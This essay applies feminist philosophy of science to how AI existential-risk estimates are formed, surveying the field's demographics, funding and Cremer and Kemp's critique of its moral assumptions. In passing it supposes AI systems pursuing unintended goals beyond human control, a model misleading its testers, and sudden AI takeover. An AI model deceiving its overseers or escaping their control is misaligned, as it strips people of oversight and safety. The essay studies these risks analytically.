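# Feminist philosophy of science and the study of existential risk from AI

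## Why might it matter who estimates the risk?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. People dispute this definition, partly because they disagree about which losses are drastic enough to count. Many of those who study the risk nonetheless estimate the probability of such a catastrophe, often within a stated period. Feminist philosophers of science, whose field matured in the 1980s, ask how gender, and social position more widely, affect what scientists study and conclude. Many of them argue that a research community whose members are too alike will make mistakes that its members cannot easily see. They developed this argument through work on biology, medicine and the social sciences. If it holds there, it may apply more strongly to people who estimate the risk from AI, because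 they have so little data to check their estimates against.

### Estimating something that has never happened

No AI system has ever caused human extinction, so researchers cannot use past cases to estimate the probability that one will, as an insurer can for house fires. They rely instead on arguments, models, analogies and expert opinion, each of which requires someone to make judgements.

One argument for concern might be that companies will build systems more capable than people, some of those systems will pursue goals their makers did not intend, and people will fail to stop them. Whoever makes such an argument has to decide which premises to include and how plausible each one is. A model can then estimate the risk by multiplying the probabilities of the steps. Suppose a catastrophe requires four steps, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones have happened. An analyst who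 gives every step 50% gets a risk of about 6%, while one who gives every step 80% gets about 41%. They have no frequency data to determine which value to use, whether four is the right number of steps, or how much to add for routes to catastrophe that the model leaves out.

Much of the answer also depends on which analogy the estimator chooses. If advanced AI resembles the arrival of humans among other large animals, the outlook is poor for humans, who would now be the less capable species, but if it resembles electricity, the outlook is mostly good.

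Finally, in expert elicitation, organisers ask people for probabilities under a set procedure, sometimes with rounds of discussion, and then combine the answers. The data are the respondents' judgements, and the organisers use their own judgement when they decide who counts as an expert and whom to invite. Elicitation is also less independent of the other methods than it looks, because the respondents have usually already encountered the arguments, models and analogies.

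The AI existential-risk community (the researchers, funders and forecasters concerned with AI catastrophe) has historical ties to the effective altruism and rationalist movements and to longtermism, a moral view. Effective altruism is a philosophical and charitable movement that took shape around 2010, largely at Oxford. Its members try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, and some concluded that reducing existential risk was among the best uses of these resources. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Because extinction would prevent all later generations from existing, longtermists attach great value to even a small reduction in its probability. The rationalist movement grew up in the late 2000s around blogs, notably LessWrong, which Eliezer Yudkowsky founded. Rationalists study common errors of reasoning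 and like to state their beliefs as numerical probabilities, and they were discussing the dangers of advanced AI when few academics were. Many people who now work on the risk belong to neither movement.

### How evidence comes to support a hypothesis

Feminist philosophers start from the idea of situated knowledge, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science* defines as knowledge that reflects the particular perspective of the knower. For example, a thief sees a lock as an obstacle, while its owner sees it as security. A patient thinks his chest pain is a heart attack, but his doctor, who has different background beliefs, diagnoses heartburn. Social position matters because it affects what people experience, what others tell them, which skills they acquire and what strikes them as important. Feminist epistemologists are interested in harder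 cases, where people have to interpret what they find. They do not hold that the truth of "2+2=4" or "grass is green" varies with gender, though critics sometimes miss this.

The standard explanation in philosophy of science for why interpretation leaves so much room is underdetermination, the thesis that data alone never single out one theory as the right one. In Helen Longino's version, from *Cognitive and Non-Cognitive Values in Science* (1996), a hypothesis nearly always claims more than the data contain. For example, the data may be a correlation, while the hypothesis is about a cause. Closing that gap takes more than logic. It also takes a background assumption, a belief (often unstated) that makes the data count for or against the hypothesis. Two people with different background assumptions can therefore take the same data as evidence for different hypotheses without either making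 a mistake in reasoning.

Longino was not writing about AI, but her point applies to it fairly easily. Suppose a laboratory reports that one of its models misled the people testing it. A reader who assumes that such behaviour grows with a model's abilities will take the report as evidence for a coming catastrophe. Another reader, who assumes that the artificial set-up of the test produced the behaviour and that engineers can train it away, will take it as weak evidence of danger, perhaps even mildly good news, since the testers caught it. To settle their disagreement, the two readers would have to argue about their assumptions, because rereading the report would not resolve it.

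That argument only starts if somebody disagrees. When everyone in a field holds the same assumption, nobody has a reason to defend it or even write it down, and it can be mistaken for a fact. Longino therefore wants criticism from people with different points of view, under conditions she sets out in detail, so that no assumption prevails merely because it is common or unnoticed.

In *Gender and the Biological Sciences* (1994), Kathleen Okruhlik argues that where a hypothesis came from and what its inventors took for granted can matter even if scientists test it flawlessly. Scientists compare a theory only with the rivals that somebody has thought of and developed. If the same social influence shaped all of those rivals, a perfect procedure will select the best of a skewed set. Worse, the winner will look better confirmed with each similarly skewed competitor it beats.

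Okruhlik also takes up an objection from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who thought that others made too much of underdetermination. He pointed out that scientists never face an infinity of equally good theories. They are lucky to have two credible ones, and in time they find good reasons to prefer one of them. Okruhlik replies that this leaves open why scientists were considering those two theories. Her reply seems right, but it establishes only that good method cannot guarantee freedom from a shared bias. Somebody has to investigate separately whether a particular field has one.

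Failed predictions offer limited protection against a mistaken belief, because a scientist can always blame some other assumption for the failure. Okruhlik takes an example from the biologist Anne Fausto-Sterling, the nineteenth-century attempt to explain women's supposedly lower intelligence by measuring heads. Brain size alone would have ranked elephants above people, so researchers tried the ratio of brain to body. They dropped that measure when it favoured women, and turned to the bones of the face, then the frontal lobes, then the parietal lobes. Throughout, they continued to believe that women were less intelligent and that biology was the reason.

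### Hunters and gatherers

The study of human origins shows what can happen when a rival does appear. In April 1966 some 75 anthropologists, most of them men, met in Chicago for a conference called Man the Hunter, and a book of the same name came out two years later. *The Meanings and Dividends of Man the Hunter* (Venkataraman, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) re-examines what the contributors wrote. In one chapter, Sherwood Washburn and Lancaster connected hunting with much of what is peculiar to humans, including tools, extensive cooperation among males and the lasting bond between mates. Anyone who accepts this reads the archaeological remains as a record of what males were doing, taking stone tools to be hunters' tools and better stone tools to be evidence of better hunters.

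The same book contained a finding that fitted this picture badly. Richard Lee, one of the organisers, had measured what the !Kung, a foraging people of southern Africa, ate, and found that the plants women gathered made up 60 to 80% of the diet by weight.

By the mid-1970s several women anthropologists, among them Sally Slocum, Nancy Tanner and Adrienne Zihlman, had attacked the hunting account. According to TrowelBlazers' *Adrienne Zihlman* (2016), Tanner and Zihlman argued against it using biologists' own theories of sexual selection and parental investment, which explain how animals compete for mates and care for their young. The rival account, often called "woman the gatherer", made females the likely inventors of tools. Okruhlik quotes a 1983 comparison of the two accounts by Longino and Ruth Doell. On the gathering account, pregnancy and breastfeeding put females under greater nutritional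 stress, and they responded by making tools for digging, for carrying and preparing food, and for fending off predators while they gathered. Tool use would then have begun much earlier than the hunting theorists thought, with sticks and reeds instead of stone.

Sticks and reeds rot, so both the hunting and gathering accounts would lead us to expect early sites where only stone tools remain. Hunting theorists take the stones to be the first tools, while gathering theorists take them to be the first tools that lasted. Before the gathering account was proposed, hardly anyone had reason to ask what the missing wood meant. Okruhlik adds that the gathering account doesn't need to be true for the example to work, because it
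 exposed how much the usual reading depended on an assumption about males.

Both men and women helped change the reading. A man collected the key figure and published it at the conference whose title critics later attacked. Women turned the critique into a competing theory of human origins. Okruhlik concedes that men could have done the same work, but thinks it no accident that such hypotheses appeared as women gained political power and places in the universities. The timing fits her view, but it also fits the view that the women's movement changed what everyone, including men, was willing to ask, and one episode is not enough to tell which view is right.

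The standard account also needs some correction. Venkataraman and colleagues show that the contributors to the 1968 book disagreed about nearly everything, and that only a minority of them emphasized male hunting. The cruder story of violent ape-men came from the anatomist Raymond Dart and the playwright Robert Ardrey, and professional anthropologists were already attacking it in the 1950s. The debate continues. Scientific American's *The Theory That Men Evolved to Hunt and Women Evolved to Gather* takes the challenge further by rejecting the idea that prehistoric hunting was men's work alone, while Hoffman, Farquharson and Venkataraman (2023), in *The ecological and social context of women's hunting in small-scale societies*, note that women hunt in some foraging societies and not in others.

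It is uncertain how much of this applies to AI. The hunting account was about men and women, so it is unsurprising that gender affected how people read the evidence. Anke Bueter acknowledges in *Feminist Philosophy of Science* (2024) that theories in physics, chemistry and mathematics do not usually contain gender stereotypes, because their objects have no gender. Estimates of AI risk fall between these cases, because they depend partly on how machine learning works and partly on how companies, governments and armies will behave. A person's social experience could plausibly matter when judging the behavior of these institutions. The published examples are also subject to a selection effect, since philosophers write up the cases in which a like-minded community went wrong, and nobody has compiled a matching list of those that got things right.

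### Bias and noise

Forecasters can be wrong because of bias or noise. Bueter adopts the epidemiologist David Sackett's definition of bias as a process that tends to produce results that differ *systematically* from the truth. Bias shifts estimates in one direction, while noise makes some too high and others too low.

The difference matters because averaging cures only one of them. Let *t* be the probability that the available evidence warrants, *b* an error that all forecasters share, and *e* the personal error of each one, which is zero on average and has standard deviation *σ*. Each forecaster then reports *t + b + e*. If the personal errors are independent, the average of *n* forecasts has an expected squared error of

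*b*² + *σ*²/*n*.

Averaging more forecasts reduces the effect of personal errors but not of shared ones. If personal errors have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, averaging a hundred forecasts reduces that noise to 2 points. But if all hundred forecasters also share an assumption that adds 10 points, the average remains about 10 points too high, and adding a thousand more forecasters of the same kind would not help. Close agreement among similar people is hard to interpret because either a good method or a shared mistake can produce it.

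Small biases can also compound. In the four-step model above, raising the probability of every step from 50% to 60% roughly doubles the final figure, from about 6% to about 13%. A group that was slightly too pessimistic at each step, for the same reason, would end up far too pessimistic overall, and shared optimism would have the opposite effect. Knowing only that a group's members are alike doesn't tell us which error to expect.

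A further problem with AI catastrophe is that nobody knows *t*. Bueter's wider sense of bias suits this situation better, because it counts research as biased if there are good reasons to think that it could have been systematically better. A critic can try to show this without knowing the right answer, for instance by finding an assumption that the forecasters never examined and that shifts their estimates in one direction.

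### Fairness, attention and accuracy

People who complain that a field is too homogeneous may mean any of three things. They may mean that participation is unfair, because some people never get the training, jobs or grants. They may mean that the field studies the wrong things, for example extinction rather than the harm AI does to people now. Or they may mean that its probability estimates are inaccurate.

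The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Science* distinguishes matters of equity, which include access to science and the neglect of women's lives as a subject, from errors in the content of research. Heart disease shows why the distinction is useful. Researchers gave priority to men, who on average fall ill younger, often during their working lives. One can object to that choice about whose illness mattered more even if every result about men was correct. Doctors also made a factual error that no priorities could justify. They expected heart attacks in women to look like those in men and so, as Bueter recounts, missed many of them.

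The complaints affect one another. People excluded from a field cannot dispute its assumptions, and harms that nobody studies will be missing from its models. Standpoint theorists, who hold that critical reflection on a subordinate social position can yield a better understanding of power, connect the complaints more closely. But answering one complaint does not answer the others. Unfair hiring is wrong even if it changes no forecasts, and a field that hires fairly could still publish an estimate ten times too high. Someone who says that homogeneity has made estimates of AI risk inaccurate therefore has to identify the faulty assumption, show that the community shares it, and show whether it raises or lowers the estimates.

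## How alike are the people who study AI existential risk?

A research community can be homogeneous demographically (who its members are), intellectually (what they assume) and institutionally (who trains, hires and funds them). A group can be homogeneous in one way but not another. Ten people from ten countries who trained at the same laboratory, for example, may share most of their assumptions. Intellectual homogeneity matters most to the argument about unnoticed assumptions, but it is the hardest to measure, and most available figures are about gender and race.

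The AI existential-risk community has no membership list, so anyone describing it has to use figures for groups that overlap with it, such as a movement, a training programme or the people who publish in a particular literature.

### Gender, race and nationality

The effective altruism movement surveys its members every year or two, and 2,078 people took part in 2024. Of these, 68.8% were men and 26.3% women, and 75% described themselves as white. Their median age was 31. About a third lived in the United States, 13.5% in the United Kingdom, and about 7% in low- and middle-income countries. Among those who named a university, nearly 30% had attended one ranked in the top 25.

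The share of women had fallen from 29.3% in 2022. That is a little more than chance sampling would usually produce, but around 40% fewer people answered in 2024, so the drop may only reflect who replied. Over a longer period the share of women has hardly changed (it was 26.1% in 2017), whereas the white share has fallen from 88.5% to 75%. People who joined recently are less likely to be men than people who joined early, either because the movement now recruits more women or because women leave it sooner. *EA Survey 2022* found no significant difference in dropout between men and women, which favours the recruitment explanation.

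Many effective altruists work on global poverty or animal welfare, so these figures describe the whole movement rather than the risk researchers within it. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports on a sample closer to those researchers. In 2024 AE Studio, an organisation that favours neglected lines of research, surveyed about 125 people who work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, so about a dozen of the respondents were women. AE Studio recruited nearly everyone through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, so it probably missed researchers who read neither.

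MATS is a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. By its organisers' count, in the winter of 2023–24 it had four men for every woman among its fellows and twelve men for every woman among its mentors.

*The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) reviews 1,105 documents, narrowed from 3,437 that used the term "global catastrophic risk" or "existential risk". Global catastrophic risk includes disasters that would kill a large fraction of humanity without ending it. Jehn and his colleagues guessed authors' genders from first names and found that about 75% were men. None of the ten most prolific authors was a woman. Authors in the United States and the United Kingdom contributed around 60% of the publications, and most of the rest came from other wealthy countries. Only about a quarter of each year's publications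 focus on AI, but their authors are also heavily male. The review leaves out much of the technical work on AI risk, because researchers often publish it on internet forums instead of in journals.

Part of the imbalance comes from the occupations that supply the field. According to MATS, about 80% of software engineers and physicists are men. Women made up 30.5% of AI professionals worldwide in 2024 and 34.3% of those in the United States in 2025, according to figures based on LinkedIn profiles and compiled by WomenTech Network. They made up 26% of new hires into American AI jobs in 2025, compared with half of new hires into other jobs.

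| Group | Women | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 26% | The movement's survey |
| Authors on global catastrophic risk | about 25% | Jehn and colleagues |
| Alignment researchers, 2024 | about 10% | AE Studio |
| MATS mentors, winter 2023–24 | about 8% | MATS |
| MATS fellows, winter 2023–24 | about 20% | MATS |
| Software engineers | about 20% | MATS |
| AI professionals on LinkedIn, worldwide, 2024 | 31% | WomenTech Network |
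| New hires into US AI jobs, 2025 | 26% | WomenTech Network |

The movement and the literature are thus only slightly more male than the AI workforce, and the gender ratio among MATS fellows matches that in software engineering. Alignment researchers and mentors are more heavily male. Seniority might explain the ratio among mentors, since LinkedIn's analysts found the gender gap in AI widest among leaders, as CIO Dive reported. But AE Studio saw no major difference in the ratio when it separated its respondents by experience. The kind of work may matter more, since women who apply to MATS lean towards governance and men towards studying the inner workings of models. A survey of technical researchers will therefore find a higher share of men than a survey of the whole field would.

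Race is harder to compare. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, describe AI research as dominated by white and Asian, English-speaking men. Only about 10% of the effective altruists surveyed in 2024 were Asian, so the movement may well be whiter than AI research. It is unclear whether the people who estimate AI risk are also whiter than AI researchers.

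The source of the imbalance matters to anyone trying to correct it. MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* compares how men and women fared in selection. In the summer 2026 round, mentors judged 8.3% of male applicants and 7.0% of female applicants good enough for a place, a gap that could easily be due to chance, and in two of the three earlier rounds women did better than men. Women are therefore a minority there because fewer of them apply, not because of how applicants are selected. Longino's argument still applies even though the field inherited its imbalance, because an assumption that most software engineers share is just as hard to notice when it is also common elsewhere.

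### Moral views, politics and disciplines

About 55% of the alignment researchers AE Studio surveyed called themselves politically progressive to some degree, and only four identified as conservative. On a questionnaire about moral values, they gave little weight to tradition and tended to value liberty highly. Effective altruists in a parallel survey gave tradition as little weight but compassion more. Because the questionnaire measures people's values rather than which moral theory they accept, it cannot show how many are utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce.

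The parallel survey covered about 250 effective altruists who did not work on technical alignment. Only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes, which aim to benefit the far future, should be the movement's main focus, but respondents predicted that more than 40% would. They also overestimated how promising their peers found work on AI risk. Alignment researchers misjudged one another too, thinking that their colleagues generally expected artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) within five years, when in 2024 most did not.

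A community can therefore look more uniform to its members than it is. This could do some of the same damage as real uniformity, because people who think everyone else accepts an assumption may see little point in disputing it. But the alignment researchers accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues favoured. They also generally doubted that the field was on course to solve alignment, or that its projects covered the range of plausible approaches.

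There is less evidence about researchers' disciplines. One of AE Studio's respondents complained that computer scientists who know little about human nature dominate alignment research, and others asked for more psychology, law, sociology and philosophy. AE Studio reported the complaint without endorsing it, and a count of researchers' degrees would be better evidence.

Researchers' reading is easier to trace. Jehn and colleagues grouped publications by how many references they shared, and found that the papers on AI overlap heavily with the field's founding texts. They name Nick Bostrom, Toby Ord and Milan Ćirković as probably the field's most influential authors, and note that many early researchers, including Bostrom, had ties to transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings. The overlap shows a common starting point but doesn't establish agreement, because authors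 also cite work they reject, and some of the AI papers argue that the danger is exaggerated. Luke Kemp, who co-wrote the review, had gone further in 2021, when he and Carla Zoe Cremer criticised the field for relying on what they called a techno-utopian approach.

### Training, jobs and money

In the summer of 2022, MATS had 31 fellows and seven mentors. By 2026 it was placing about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each round. It has supported more than 500 researchers since late 2021. MATS estimates that about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security and that around 10% have helped found an organisation or research team. Its mentors' views on what makes a good question will therefore influence much later research.

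Many of those mentors work for AI companies (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) or for specialist safety groups such as Redwood Research. Others work at the RAND Corporation or the British government's AI Security Institute. A hundred mentors presumably disagree more than seven did, but a newcomer's career still depends partly on people already in the field. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 how the programme had helped them, 32 mentioned better research or technical skills, 24 mentioned professional connections and 21 mentioned a reference from their mentor. Only 123 alumni took part, and they chose to, so the answers probably overrepresent those the programme helped.

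Outside the training programmes, Jehn and colleagues found that many of the most prolific authors worked at a few institutes, including Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed. Because there are so few institutes and most conferences are in Britain or the United States, researchers elsewhere have trouble entering the field. But authorship is most concentrated in the founding texts and in work on food supplies after a disaster, and is more widely spread in the AI papers.

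The only evidence on funding is two remarks by insiders. AE Studio noticed that the causes receiving the most money were closer to what effective altruists thought their peers favoured than to what those peers actually favoured. It suggested that major funders such as Open Philanthropy cared more about existential risk than ordinary members did. MATS remarked that AI safety funders seemed to set a high bar for speculative research into new approaches. If a few like-minded funders pay for most of the work, applicants have a reason to adopt their assumptions, or at least to write proposals as if they had. Neither remark includes each funder's share of the money, which we would need to judge how strong this pressure is.

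Other AI researchers depend on a different source of money. Casper and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2023. They also cite a finding that most computer science academics have at some time worked for a large technology company or taken its money. These companies benefit if regulators think the risks are small, while an organisation set up to reduce existential risk would have trouble justifying itself if the risks were small. Financial pressure could therefore raise risk estimates among existential risk researchers and lower them among other AI researchers.

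### The spread of concern by 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Fortune (2026) also listed Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment work at Google DeepMind. The programmer Simon Willison put the number of signers at 1,324 by early August.

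The letter calls for the means to slow development if that becomes necessary, and signing it did not require estimating a probability. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely, or who worries mainly about cyberattacks, could therefore sign it sincerely. The letter is good evidence that powerful people inside the industry take the dangers seriously, but much weaker evidence that they agree on how large the risk of extinction is.

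The letter does show one kind of institutional variety, since it records concern among people whose employers have a commercial reason to play down the danger. But several of those companies also supply mentors to MATS, so some of the signers may be long-standing members of the risk community who now work in industry. Many of the signers were also colleagues, and they could see who else had signed, so their signatures are not a thousand independent judgements.

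The letter also doesn't show whether the community has become more demographically diverse. In *Pacing the Frontier*, the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signers on the day it appeared, when 867 people had signed by name and 267 anonymously. The names would give at best a rough idea of gender, and nothing would be known about the anonymous signers.

The MATS figures are more useful because they show both growth and composition. Women's share of applicants rose from 24% to 31% over the four rounds ending in summer 2026. The number of applicants whom mentors judged good enough more than doubled, from 47 to 107, but women's share of that group was 30%, 21%, 31% and then 28%. MATS approximated the mentors' verdicts in the first two rounds, so small differences mean little. On this evidence, the field has grown a great deal, while the balance of men and women among its likely recruits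 has stayed about the same.

Jehn and colleagues counted about 10 publications in 2010 and more than 150 in 2023. Over that time, the subject matter also spread from mostly philosophical questions to topics such as food security. Some of the new topics did not bring in more women; about 85% of the authors on food security and resilience are men. Only the publications on pandemics and biotechnology come close to an even split, probably because they draw on medicine and the life sciences, where more women work. If so, recruiting from those disciplines would change the gender balance of AI risk research more than hiring more software engineers.

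## What do critics say this has done to the field's beliefs?

The most detailed criticism of the field's assumptions came from two people inside it: Carla Zoe Cremer, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Luke Kemp, then at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. In *Democratising Risk* (2021; later version published as a book chapter in 2024), they argued that a narrow set of moral beliefs had distorted the study of existential risk. They write about existential risk in general, with AI as one example, and draw on democratic theory and disaster research instead of feminist philosophy. Their complaint resembles Longino's because they think researchers have built moral assumptions into their definitions and methods, sometimes without noticing.

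### Three beliefs behind the founding texts

Cremer and Kemp call the field's original and most influential outlook the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Transhumanists hope for enhanced beings, which might include cyborgs and digital minds. Total utilitarians value an extra happy life equally, no matter who lives it or when. Strong longtermists hold that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future.

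Someone who accepts all three will conclude that an advanced civilisation could contain a vast number of happy lives, that failing to reach it would be an existential catastrophe, and that we have an overwhelming duty to prevent that failure. This reasoning depends heavily on how many people could exist in the future. Cremer and Kemp cite a low estimate that 10¹⁶ people could still come to exist if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, lowering the probability of extinction by one in a million would save 10 billion lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people now alive. Estimates that include space settlement and simulated minds go as high as 10⁵⁸.

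Cremer and Kemp find these beliefs in Nick Bostrom's papers from 2002 to 2013 and in popular books such as Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. They describe an ideal type, a simplified picture that real authors match to varying degrees. This makes their description hard to refute, since an author who rejects one of the beliefs can still count as an example. The description also fits the books better than it fits effective altruists, since most of those in AE Studio's survey did not agree that longtermist causes should come first.

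Defenders of the field reply that people can reach the same priorities from much more ordinary beliefs. For example, a person might have no interest in digital minds, hope that 8 billion unmodified humans will go on living on Earth for 100,000 years, and value a future life at 1% of a present one. If people live for 80 years, about 10 trillion of them would be born in that time. Even at 1%, they would matter as much as 100 billion people alive today, more than twelve times the world's population. For many practical purposes, this person would agree with a techno-utopian about preventing extinction.

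Cremer and Kemp accept that many moral theories condemn extinction, but deny that these theories therefore support strong longtermism. They cite the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because it would prevent billions of births. Someone with that view has a strong reason to prevent a violent extinction, but much less reason to object if humanity stops inventing things.

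Whether the defenders' reply works for AI depends on how large the risk is. If AI had a 5% chance of killing everyone now alive, the expected toll would be 400 million deaths, and nobody would need to count future generations to make the risk a priority. If the chance were one in a billion, the expected toll would be eight deaths, and only an enormous future population could justify the attention. So the defenders can do without longtermism only if the risk estimates are roughly right, which the critics doubt.

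### How unusual the beliefs are

Cremer and Kemp cite two surveys to show that few people share the techno-utopian outlook. In one, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results. Total utilitarianism is only one of those theories, so its supporters must be a smaller group. The other survey collected 760 responses from members of the World Transhumanist Association in 2007. Respondents were 90% male, with a median age in the early thirties.

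Neither survey is strong evidence for the claim. Philosophers are not the public, and they disagree so much about moral theory that most theories would look unpopular among them. The transhumanist survey describes who had joined an association almost twenty years ago. It doesn't show how many people would accept transhumanist ideas if asked, which Cremer and Kemp say nobody knows, or how many risk researchers are transhumanists.

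The critics have a better argument that doesn't rely on a survey. Under Bostrom's original definition, an existential catastrophe is a failure to reach "technological maturity", roughly the highest feasible level of productivity and control over nature. That definition covers both a nuclear war that kills everyone and a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress. Most people would probably be astonished to see these put in the same category.

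Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative moral view is not necessarily wrong. The first people to condemn slavery, for example, were also a minority. But they argue that relying on one unusual outlook alone is dangerous when people are this uncertain about morality, politics and the facts.

Some defenders answer that a small field is entitled to specialise. People who care intensely about the far future will naturally be overrepresented among those who study extinction, just as bird lovers are among ornithologists. Other moral outlooks dominate other fields, and people with each outlook may do better by their own standards if they concentrate on what they value most. Cremer and Kemp object that these specialists also seek influence. The UN Secretary-General has used the idea of existential risk in a report on his plans, and a think tank has brought the field's advice to the British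 government. The defenders reply that many people help make the laws in a democracy, so a view that is dominant in a research field won't necessarily prevail in parliament.

Although specialisation is a good defence of an unusual choice of subject, it does little to defend a probability that outsiders are supposed to use. A minister who doesn't share an ornithologist's enthusiasm for birds can ignore it, but she can't easily check whether a forecaster's estimate of the probability of extinction is too high or too low.

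### Values inside a definition

Later definitions of existential risk look more neutral than Bostrom's. Ord defines it as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and another version refers to the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. Neither specifies what "potential" or "value" consists of. Cremer and Kemp think this is worse, because anyone who applies such a definition has to decide what counts as potential or value, and readers may not notice what was decided. They observe that *The Precipice* dwells on expansion into space when describing humanity's potential, and treats a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe. They prefer Bostrom's wording in one respect, because it states a value openly and readers can allow for it.

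Ord suggests that humanity should first make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp consider this circular, because nobody can list the threats to our potential without already having some idea of what it is. They accept that almost nobody wants a nuclear winter or an asteroid strike, so we can act against those before the discussion is over. Their objection is therefore weak against work on extinction and much stronger against work on the other outcomes that count as existential.

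Researchers have to choose among these definitions when they write about AI. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) compares Bostrom's definition, which covers all intelligent life originating on Earth, with Ord's, and deliberately follows Ord in focusing on humanity. If AI systems replaced us and went on to have rich lives of their own, whether this was a catastrophe for humanity would depend on whether "humanity" includes such successors. Under Bostrom's definition it might not be a catastrophe, because the AI systems would be intelligent life that originated on Earth.

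### From values to probabilities

Cremer and Kemp argue that moral assumptions distort the analysis of risk, but they seldom distinguish assumptions that change a probability estimate from those that change something else. A researcher's values could enter the analysis in at least four places.

The definition of existential risk determines which outcomes its probability covers. Suppose an analyst gives a 3% chance that AI causes extinction, a 4% chance that people survive under a permanent tyranny, and a 5% chance that they live comfortably but never advance. She will report an existential risk of 3%, 7% or 12%, depending on which outcomes she counts, although her beliefs about the future are the same each time. Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe from all causes over the next century at one in six, and Cremer and Kemp note that journalists repeatedly misreported this as the chance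 of extinction. Forecasters can avoid this confusion by giving a separate probability for each outcome.

The choice of scenarios mostly changes what people study. A researcher who works on sudden takeovers by a single AI system will learn little about harms that accumulate over decades. Cremer and Kemp complain that the field looks for single hazards capable of killing everyone, whereas disaster researchers also examine how exposed and vulnerable people are and how they respond. A narrow list of scenarios makes the estimated total probability too low only if the estimator treats the list as complete. But estimators may also give the listed scenarios too much probability, which could make the total too high. Cremer and Kemp suspect that AI receives priority partly because people can tell a fuller story about how it might kill everyone.

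Values can alter a probability more directly when the evidence is weak. Suppose one analyst starts with a 2% probability that AI will cause a catastrophe and another starts with 20%. Both then learn something that is twice as likely to occur if the danger is real. Bayes' rule, which specifies how much evidence should change a probability, would move them to about 4% and 33%. If the evidence were a thousand times as likely given real danger, they would move to about 95% and over 99%, and their starting points would hardly matter. Nobody has evidence that strong about an AI catastrophe, so the analysts' estimates still depend heavily on whatever shaped their starting points.

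Cremer and Kemp conclude that estimates based on so much speculation will to some degree reflect researchers' preferences, biases and imagination. That seems right, but they do not establish whether techno-utopian preferences lead researchers to overestimate or underestimate the risk. A researcher who longs for digital minds might underestimate the danger of building them. If she also believes that 10⁵⁸ lives depend on the outcome, she might be too quick to see threats.

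Finally, researchers have to choose which error they fear more. Philosophers call the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence *inductive risk*. Heather Douglas and others argue that when such errors would harm people, social and political values should influence how much evidence we demand. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) adapts the argument to the choice of a definition for artificial general intelligence. It applies just as naturally to warnings of extinction. Let *M* be the cost of missing a real danger and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If a precaution would work, it is worth taking when the probability of the danger is greater than

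*F* / (*F* + *M*).

The threshold is 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, and 0.1% if it is 999 times as bad. Someone who includes all future generations in *M* will want precautions at almost any probability. People who fear what governments do in emergencies will set *F* higher and demand more evidence.

One could object that this is a reason to act on a probability, not to change it, since forecasters can report what they believe and let others decide what to do. But forecasters make many small judgements before they arrive at a number, such as whether an ambiguous experiment counts as a warning sign. A forecaster who settles every doubtful case on the side of caution will end up with a higher probability, perhaps without realising it. This is a plausible way for a community's values to bias its estimates, though Cremer and Kemp do not measure how often it happens.

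Defenders of the field also reply that people who disagree about the probability of catastrophe mostly disagree about how the world will go, not about definitions or ethics. They may well be right, since changing the definition only quadrupled the imaginary analyst's figure, which is too small an effect to explain why one person says 1% and another says 50%. Longino's worry still applies, though, because beliefs about how the world will go are also background assumptions that a like-minded community can fail to examine.

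### Can anyone stop the technology?

Cremer and Kemp do accuse the field of one such belief, technological determinism, which holds that technology advances along a largely fixed path whatever people decide. Bostrom conjectured that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability unless technological development ceases. Others argue that military and economic competition compels states to build whatever gives them an advantage, or that trying to stop a technology is a poor use of effort. Cremer and Kemp think that each version leads researchers to neglect bans and moratoriums. They note that Ord's *The Precipice* recommends research into aligned AI rather than measures to delay or halt development, even though he considers AI the largest source of existential risk.

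The critics' charge that the field wrongly assumes nobody can stop AI is their most useful one for anyone interested in accuracy, because it implies that the field overestimates the risk. Suppose an analyst thinks a certain kind of AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if someone built it. If she is certain that someone will build it, her estimate of the risk is 20%. If she thinks governments have an even chance of preventing it from being built, her estimate drops to 10%.

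The evidence that the assumption is wrong is suggestive but limited. Cremer and Kemp's main example is weather warfare. The United States tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt enemy supplies. A 1976 convention then prohibited hostile uses of such techniques and seems to have curtailed research. But weather weapons were never expected to be as profitable as AI, and far fewer laboratories were trying to make them.

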